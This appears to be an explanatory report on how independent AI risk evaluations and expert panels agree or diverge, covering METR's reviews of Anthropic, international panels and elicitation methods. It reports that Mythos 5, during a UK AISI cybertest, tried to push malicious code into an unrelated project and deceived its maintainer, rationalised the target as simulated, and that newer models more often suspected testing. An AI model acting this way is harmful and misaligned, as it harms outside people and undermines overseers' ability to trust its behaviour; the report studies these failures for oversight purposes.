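|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current model | 20% | 2% | 25% | 0.1% |
| B, current model | 0.5% | 40% | 50% | 0.1% |
| A, next model | 80% | 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| B, next model | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16% |

Reviewers A and B give the current model the same risk estimate. A bases it on the alignment training and the safeguards, while B bases it only on the model not being capable enough to cause harm. They also agree on how capable the next model is, but B's estimate of its risk is 40 times A's.

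New evidence about the current model would also separate the two reviewers' estimates. If someone proved that the safeguards never work, A's estimate would rise fourfold and B's would only double, so A, who had trusted the safeguards, would become more worried than B.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion can make it more secure, because it still has support if one of them fails. But both arguments have to be good, and METR had little confidence in much of Anthropic's. METR's agreement with Anthropic mostly supports the claim about capabilities. For the claims about alignment and safeguards, readers still have little evidence beyond Anthropic's own assurances.

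METR's reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research show that an evaluator can agree with a risk verdict while disputing the grounds for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's verdict of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 but not its evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR now thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A summary saying only that METR agrees the risk is low would be accurate for either review, but it would omit the disagreement that matters most for the next model.

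### Two assessments of one incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in July that models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and deceived its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

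AISI and Anthropic each investigated why the model had done this and published their findings on the same day in October. Both replayed the worst run in simulation and changed the information given to the model to see whether it would stop, but their main results look contradictory.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rewrote the model's summary of its own work for AISI. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, though when asked directly it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

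According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer.

When the replays started probably explains most of the difference. AISI's replays started when the model was about to submit its malicious code. When Anthropic started from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped in only 2% of replays, and in 5% if the record was edited to make clear that the developers were real. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, but a company that had commissioned only one investigation could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether warnings work.

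The investigators offered different explanations, which could both be right. Anthropic suggested "momentum", in which a model that has started a course of action tends to continue it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, which would be expected if it were defending a course it had already chosen. AISI said it did not have enough information about training to be confident of the cause.

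Newer Anthropic models behaved better in both investigations. Järviniemi's team also built 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so 0% to 1% of the time. But these newer models also recognised much more often that someone might be testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs.

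XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI says its evidence can't separate the two explanations. Both organizations agree on the result, but its cause matters outside the laboratory because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could behave worse in ordinary use.

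#### How independent the two assessments were

Anthropic calls AISI's report independent, and AISI (2026) writes that Anthropic did its own analysis independently. Each organisation designed its own experiments and wrote its own conclusions, but they started from the same transcripts and shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement that Mythos 5 behaved badly is therefore weaker evidence than two separate incidents would have been, though nobody seriously disputes the bad behaviour. The differences between the organisations are more informative because they remained after months of contact.

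Both had something to defend, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. In the model of experts with agendas, a pair of experts with shared information is most useful when their interests are opposed, as they were here. Each also accepted some of the blame. AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Admissions like these deserve more weight than either organisation's criticism of the other.

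AISI is now sharing the transcripts for another review by METR, which neither ran the test nor built the model. METR will know both published conclusions before it starts, so its review will be less independent than that of a panel working in parallel.

### When two bodies examine the same model

Clean comparisons between outside evaluators are rare. An early candidate is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company released with two reviews, one by two of its own employees and one by METR. This small test of panel dependence is not clean because Anthropic gave METR the draft internal review along with the other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore see what the internal reviewers had noticed before it had formed its own list of problems. In March, METR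 also saw the internal review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

Sharing an earlier review saves time and helps a small team find the weak points in a long document. METR could have had the same benefit by writing down a provisional verdict before opening the internal review. This would also have shown how much the internal review changed METR's verdict.

AISI has separately tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is mildly reassuring alongside Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk as very low. But AISI looked for bad behaviour in particular tests, while Anthropic estimated the chance that such behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe.

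The American and British government institutes came closer to judging the same thing in late 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Each ran its own set of hacking challenges, and they published the results together. o1 did better than the best comparison model on the American challenges and worse on the British ones. Both results could be right, because the challenges were different. But readers who saw only one set would have formed different impressions of whether o1 was an advance, depending on which set they saw. Publishing jointly lets readers see both. If the institutes had agreed on one set of challenges first, their results would have looked more consistent, but neither institute would have known more about the model.

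### The international panels

Evaluators usually judge one model or one company. Three international panels take a broader view and are much larger than any company's safety committee.

Governments at a 2023 summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 96 experts. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had the final say over the text and didn't need unanimity. The 2024 interim edition acknowledged that the contributors still disagreed on several questions, large and small.

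The EU's scientific panel has a more direct role. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. An alert is similar to a safety committee's verdict that a model may have crossed a threshold, so the choice of members could affect whether a company faces an investigation. The Act leaves the procedure for issuing alerts to separate rules.

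The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. It has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so members can agree on the evidence even if they disagree about what governments should do.

| Panel | Size | Who chooses the members | Main product |
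|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 96 experts (2025) | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | A review of the evidence |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | Advice and alerts about models |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | A yearly summary of the evidence |

Limiting how many panelists share a nationality or employer reduces one kind of composition effect. It doesn't guarantee a variety of views, since experts from 40 countries may have trained in the same few university departments and read the same papers. Rules like the UN's would still prevent a panel like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advisers are all leaders of the company.

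A report by a hundred people depends little on any ordinary contributor, but it may depend a lot on the chair and the few people who draft it. Because the report combines many judgments into one text, a sentence such as "experts disagree about loss of control" could mean that two contributors dissented or that fifty did. Without each contributor's private estimate, nobody can tell whether a different hundred people would have written the same sentence.

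The panels aren't fully separate either. Bengio also sits on the UN panel, and AISI, whose tests are part of the evidence, has hosted the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. If the UN panel and the Safety Report reach the same conclusion about a risk, that shouldn't count as two independent findings, partly because both will have relied on much the same public evidence, a good deal of which comes from AI companies and a handful of evaluators.

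### What evaluators have in common

Some of the links between evaluators are easy to miss because each one has an innocent purpose.

| Link | Example | What a second reviewer could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic decides what METR can see | A gap in what the company shares |
| Documents | AISI and Anthropic studied the same transcripts | Anything the transcripts don't record |
| Tools | Both used Claude models to run their simulations | The quirks of those models |
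| Earlier verdicts | METR read Anthropic's internal reviews | An oversight by the first reviewers |
| People | Evaluators know, and once worked with, company staff | Assumptions from the same professional circle |
| Threat models | METR assessed one kind of risk at four companies | A route to disaster that nobody listed |

Shared tools are perhaps the least obvious connection between the AISI and Anthropic investigations. AISI ran its 100 scenarios with its own version of Petri, a testing program that Anthropic created, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 as the examiner. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the outside world in its longer replays. If Claude models tend to make simulated websites look slightly fake, both investigations could have understated or overstated how cautious a model would be for the same reason.

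#### Access

METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. For the 2025 pilot, it had internal documents and interviews with staff. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. For the misalignment review, METR had only the report. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team in October, with company computers and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis.

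Greater access lets an evaluator find things a company's report leaves out, but it can also make the evaluator's judgment harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it had and hadn't been able to discuss.

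Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to conclude from it overall. A second panel is most likely to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous, but outsiders can't convene one to review the redacted evidence.

The company can also decide how long access lasts. METR has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff for eight weeks to investigate four incidents that Anthropic itself had disclosed. Both must agree to any extension, so an evaluator who hopes for one has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

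#### People and money

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant.

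METR's published reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic sends. It called one case inadequate, had low confidence in the methods of another, and thought the company might have missed its own early warning threshold. But it accepted the company's overall rating all three times. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk really was low, but so would a slightly deferential one, so the reviews can't show which METR is. Reviews of the same evidence by people outside METR's social circle would help determine this.

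Past jobs also tie evaluators to AI companies, even without friendships. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its misalignment review, used to work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience helps make them good at the job, but it may also mean that evaluators and companies find the same dangers plausible and the same tests convincing.

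METR depends on donations and AISI on the British government, so a change in one funder's priorities wouldn't directly affect the other organization. A panel with one reviewer from each would probably be more varied than a panel with two from the same organization.

#### Threat models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines, in one exercise, the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI would escape the company's control. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, because it is equally strict with all four. But if METR overlooked a way that agents could escape control, all four assessments will miss it, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

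The same problem affects a reviewer who follows the structure of a company's report. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient. To check that properly, a reviewer has to think of dangers that aren't in the report, and the report is a poor starting point for finding them.

### Shared evidence and scarce experts

An evaluator could reasonably object that much of this is unavoidable. Only the developer has the model's early versions and the records of its training and internal incidents, so any reviewer must depend on the developer for some evidence. Only a few dozen people may be able to judge a difficult question about misalignment or novel weapons, so requiring reviewers to have no connection to one another could rule out everyone competent.

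The first half of the objection is right about how much agreement can prove. Suppose a company's file has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and each panel's reading adds an independent error of 10 points. One panel will have a typical error of about 14 points. Averaging the answers of two panels that read the same file lowers the error to about 12, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to about 10. Averaging two panels that read separate files with independent errors also lowers it to about 10, so adding one panel with new evidence reduces the error about as much as adding 999 panels that read the first file.

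Researchers can still measure panel dependence when panels share a file. Parallel panels need to share one, because otherwise a difference between their verdicts could come from the files or from the panels. This ambiguity affected the American and British hacking tests and the two earthquake studies of the same nuclear plants.

Evaluators can also make themselves less dependent on a developer, though not fully independent, by running their own tests, which don't require a second copy of the developer's internal records. AISI built its 100 scenarios after the incident, so its evidence about how often models attack outsiders no longer came from a single test. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 let it reach a conclusion that Anthropic's report couldn't support.

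A shortage of experts is a stronger objection to repeating a whole evaluation than to repeating only the final judgment. Building and running tests takes months, but several groups can read the same results. As with a company's own committee, the available experts can judge in two groups and combine their opinions afterwards. METR's six embedded staff could split into two groups of three. If a quarter of a full EU panel understood a particular risk well enough to judge it, those 15 people would be enough for two panels of seven.

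Some questions may have only three or four qualified judges, all of whom know one another, and in those cases two panels wouldn't help much. The judges could still record separate estimates and reasons before they talked, and the company could ask people from neighbouring fields to check the parts of the argument that don't need rare knowledge. For instance, any careful reader with the data could have caught the missing survey answer in Anthropic's February report.

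Cotra argues that evaluators and panels both face a deeper problem because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has simply learned in training to do well on them. A reviewer of misalignment risk has no standard to check against, as a financial auditor does, and must first decide what would count as good evidence. Two competent reviewers can easily disagree about that, so the field's immaturity makes second panels more necessary but also harder to staff.

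## Trials of procedures that make panels less dependent on their members

A company that can't find enough experts for a second panel can still change how its one panel works. Researchers have tested several procedures on panels in medicine, ecology and forecasting. A procedure can affect how much a panel's members agree, how accurate the panel is, and how likely another panel is to give the same answer. Few trials measured all three, and a procedure that improves one can worsen another.

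### Private estimates before and after discussion

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk to one another but never have to agree. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a low, a high and a best estimate. A facilitator shows everyone's estimates to the group, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. Each expert then privately gives new estimates, which the facilitator averages. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends leaving names off the first estimates, so that seniority and reputation have less influence.

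In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a standard survey would find at one site. The groups discussed their answers by email for ten days. One person had put the starfish figure at 60, noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed it to 0.6, which was closer to the true figure of 0.14.

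Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups gained less, with six of the eight becoming more accurate and two becoming less accurate. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The groups' ranges, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. There was no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of this improvement may have come from having a second try.

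People typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates that could be checked, so there was little sign of herding. But if members rarely change their estimates, the panel's answer still depends mostly on who they are. Years of experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy, which suggests that a company could look beyond the most senior specialists for panel members without losing much accuracy.

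In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used IDEA in a four-year forecasting tournament with 150 participants in groups of about ten. Most people became more accurate after discussion. They also report that the dependence between people's answers, both within and between groups, was effectively the same before and after discussion. If members had just followed their group, errors within each group should have become more alike. This is encouraging evidence that people can exchange reasons without losing their independence, though again there was no comparison group. People who commented more were also more accurate, but this may be because the most diligent forecasters did both.

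### When discussion makes panels more accurate and less alike

A much larger experiment did separate the effect of discussion from the effect of answering a second time. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone answered all the questions alone again. The second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions that nobody had discussed, and by much more on those that groups had discussed.

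The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of the answers that four groups agreed on had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. In a laboratory, the average of four student groups' answers was also more accurate than the average first answer of the whole Buenos Aires crowd.

Discussion also made answers more alike within groups and less alike between groups. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers, and two groups were no more accurate than ten people. Group answers were more accurate only when there were three or more groups.

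A short calculation shows how discussion can make panels less reproducible and still improve their average. If every panel tends to miss in the same direction by some amount, and panels also vary around that miss, then

typical error² = common miss² + (spread between panels)² / number of panels.

The figures below are invented, in percentage points.

| | Common miss | Spread between panels | Typical error, one panel | Typical error, average of four panels |
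|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private averages | 10 | 6 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| After discussion | 4 | 12 | 12.6 | 7.2 |

Discussion here corrects much of the error that members share at the start, but it also shifts each panel's ratings differently. Averaging the ratings of four panels cancels much of that variation. A company with only one panel is exposed to all of the variation, and would have done slightly better to average its members' private ratings instead.

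Discussion may not reduce the error that real safety panels share, because members can't check one another's threshold judgments as easily as they can check estimates of a tower's height. If discussion leaves that error unchanged and only makes panels differ more from one another, even the average of several panels becomes less accurate.

Navajas and colleagues also found that taking one person's revised answer from each of several groups gave 26% less error, on average, than taking answers from the same number of people in complete groups. Five reviewers who have each discussed a model with different colleagues may therefore be more accurate as a panel than five who all discussed it together.

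### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A panel can also give more weight to members with a good record. Roger Cooke's method, which dates from the 1980s, starts with test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and middle values, and so on. An expert's weight depends on how well their answers fit this pattern and on how narrow their ranges are, so nobody can earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

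Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this with data from 49 studies and 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the panels on the rest. In 42 of the 49, weighting improved the combined score for the accuracy and narrowness of the ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, and accuracy fell slightly.

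How a panel combines its members' answers matters even without weights. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the middle of their averaged probabilities, and 1.65 times as large as taking the middle of a weighted average of those probabilities. Weighting cut the error by only about another 12%, and that figure may overstate the benefit because the same questions were used to set the weights and test them.

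Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that adding experts, or choosing more varied ones, can make an average of single best guesses less accurate, because very large errors are common enough to dominate the average. When experts give probability distributions instead, adding experts and choosing more varied ones both help. A safety committee that wants to benefit from its members' variety should therefore ask them for probability distributions.

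Weighting by performance can also make the result depend more on one member. In the studies where weighting helped most, the best expert received all the weight. A second panel without that expert might well reach a different answer, so weighting can improve accuracy without making the panel more reproducible.

Hanea and colleagues tried Cooke's weights on one group of strong forecasters and found a slight improvement that could have been due to chance. An AI company using these weights would also need suitable test questions. It could ask committee members to predict evaluation results in advance, such as what share of a set of hacking problems a model will solve. Members who predict these results well may be no better than others at judging how much harm a model could cause.

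### Postal panels and research summaries

The RAND/UCLA method normally requires experts to travel to a meeting. Washington and colleagues (2003) compared one panel that worked entirely by post with three that met in person, for the same heart procedures and for hysterectomy. The table compares their results with the agreement that Shekelle and colleagues found among panels that all met.

| Judgment | Kappa, post against meeting | Kappa among panels that met |
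|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Replacing the meeting with letters changed the verdicts about as much as replacing the members did. The two methods gave opposite verdicts, one "appropriate" and the other "inappropriate", in only three of 636 hysterectomy scenarios and none of the heart scenarios, so most of the disagreement must have involved verdicts of "uncertain". The postal panel on cataract surgery also gave that verdict unusually often.

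This doesn't show that postal panels agree with one another, since there was only one for each procedure. It also doesn't measure accuracy. But if a panel that never meets is about as reproducible as one that does, a second panel needn't cost as much as the first.

The material panels read can also affect their judgments. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes an English experiment on clinical guidelines in which 16 groups rated treatments such as antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic back pain, chronic fatigue syndrome and irritable bowel syndrome. The groups contained 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals; some had only general practitioners and others were mixed. The organisers gave some groups a review of the research and told some to assume ideal rather than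 realistic resources.

The groups' ratings agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in groups that had the review and in groups without specialists, while the assumption about resources made no difference. The specialists may have been too attached to their own treatments, or may have known about weaknesses in the research, so this result doesn't necessarily count against mixed panels. Groups also followed the evidence more readily when it matched what clinicians already believed. Giving everyone a good summary helps, but panels with different beliefs may still use it differently.

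### The arithmetic of several panels

If a company does convene more than one panel, it needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that 70% of the panels it could have chosen would find that a model had crossed a threshold. Two panels chosen independently will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With three panels, a majority will find the threshold crossed 78% of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78.

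The figure is 97% (1 − 0.3³) if a finding by any one of the three is enough, and 34% if all three must agree.

The rules also differ in reproducibility. If the company repeated the whole exercise with three new panels, the second result would differ from the first 34% of the time under the majority rule, but only 5% of the time under the rule that one panel is enough. That doesn't make the one-panel rule better, because declaring every model dangerous would give the same result every time.

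The choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one model in ten is over the threshold, and a panel flags 70% of the models over it and 20% of those that aren't. A single panel then misses 30% of the models over the threshold. The table shows how three independent panels would perform.

| Panels that must flag the model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Best rule if a miss costs |
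|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 66% | 1% | Less than 2 false alarms |
| At least two | 22% | 10% | 2 to 18 false alarms |
| At least one | 3% | 49% | More than 18 false alarms |

The figure of 18 comes from comparing the last two rules. Out of 1,000 models, acting on a single flag would catch about 19 more dangerous ones and wrongly restrict about 346 more safe ones, or about 18 for each extra dangerous model caught. If a miss could help someone cause an epidemic and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay, one flag should be enough. If a false alarm would keep a useful medical tool from patients for a year, the company could reasonably wait for two flags. It can also combine the rules, with one flag triggering temporary safeguards and two triggering expensive or lasting ones.

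All of this assumes that the panels make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that half the time the contents of the file lead every panel to the same verdict, right or wrong. Two panels judging a dangerous model would then disagree only 21% of the time instead of 42%, but the chance that all three panels miss the danger would rise from 3% to 16%. Even a hundred panels would all miss it 15% of the time, so a new test would help more than another panel.

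### Language models as panel members

Language models could make extra panels very cheap. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether models forecast better after reading one another's reasoning. They used 202 questions from a forecasting tournament whose outcomes were known but too recent to be in the models' training data. Groups of three models first answered independently, then saw the group's forecasts and explanations and answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. In some groups every model received the same background facts, and in others each received a different part of them.

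The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whatever the outcome.

| Group | Background facts | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
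| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for making four comparisons. That change was also small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the right outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The mixed groups had lower log loss than the copies even before they exchanged anything, so much of the benefit of variety may come from just taking the median of different models.

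The experiment couldn't show whether models pool facts well, because the background facts didn't noticeably improve even the independent forecasts. Each model could also revise only once, and longer exchanges might work differently.

#### Why copies add little

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. By the formula for effective panel size, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth 1.65.

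More capable models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from Google alone (0.42 against 0.40).

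Adding five weaker models to six frontier ones doubled the effective panel size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding judges to make a panel more independent helps only if they are accurate enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger gap, with a majority vote of 15 models getting 84% of questions right and the best single model 90.5%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

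A high correlation between forecasters' errors can be weak evidence of shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 yes-or-no forecasts and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the models' errors on each question all included the same outcome. Two people who knew nothing about the events could give unrelated probabilities, scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8 if half the events happened. The models may well share mistakes, but this figure doesn't show how many.

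#### Discussion among models and people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges who read a debate between two AI models about an unfamiliar technology and decided which side was right. Single human judges improved from 41% correct before the debate to 58% after it, and human panels using weighted voting improved from 46% to 65%. The panels were already 5 points ahead before the debate, which explains part of their 7-point lead after it. None of the methods the study tried for combining AI judges made them significantly more accurate as a group.

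When similar AI judges deliberated, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the right one. In varied panels, the reverse was true. Together with Schneider and Schramm's results, this suggests that an AI panel should at least contain different models, although different models still share many errors.

A model can also serve as an extra reader. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, mostly on medical topics. The researchers told it to use only older public sources, but its training data may have included the conclusions. It also agreed in direction with six clinicians on 95% of 20 items about insomnia. This makes it a fair guide to what a conventional panel would say, but not necessarily to what is correct.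 Its agreement also adds little if its answers come from the same literature as the panel's.

Copies of an AI model may be more useful for testing a procedure. Because the members would be identical, a company could run hundreds of panels on an old file, change only who speaks first, and see how often the verdict changes. People may react differently, so a procedure that passed would still need a human trial, but one that gave erratic results even with identical members would be a poor choice to start with.

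### What a company could do with one committee

Private estimates are the easiest measure to adopt. Members already read the file, so writing down a range and a reason before the meeting might take each of them half an hour, and nobody else needs access to secret material. A second private estimate after the discussion takes a few minutes. The FDA's simultaneous voting covers only this second step. Members could also say what they think the wider field would conclude, as evaluators do in the most elaborate version of the SSHAC method for earthquake hazards.

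The committee could also split in two for the first part of the meeting, with each half recording its estimates before they came together. This requires little more than a second person to chair. Comparing the two sets of estimates would give the company a rough measure of how much they depend on who is on the panel, and averaging them would combine the results of two separate discussions.

How long the procedure takes depends on how the company runs it. Hemming and colleagues took five weeks by email but thought a two-day workshop could do the same job. For dangerous material, a workshop in a secure room is also safer than sending files to experts' homes, so the low cost of postal panels matters less here than in medicine. Using language models on the company's own computers avoids that risk, but the best model available may be the one under review or a closely related one, which makes it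 a poor choice for judging the material.

A full second panel makes most sense when the first panel's private ranges fall on both sides of the threshold. The company should also repeat a few seemingly clear cases chosen at random, because a panel can be unanimous on a case where similar panels would not be. One matching verdict would be weak evidence of stability, since panels that disagree 42% of the time still agree on any one case 58% of the time. They would agree on five cases in a row only 7% of the time, so a handful of repeats could begin to show whether the committee's verdicts are stable.
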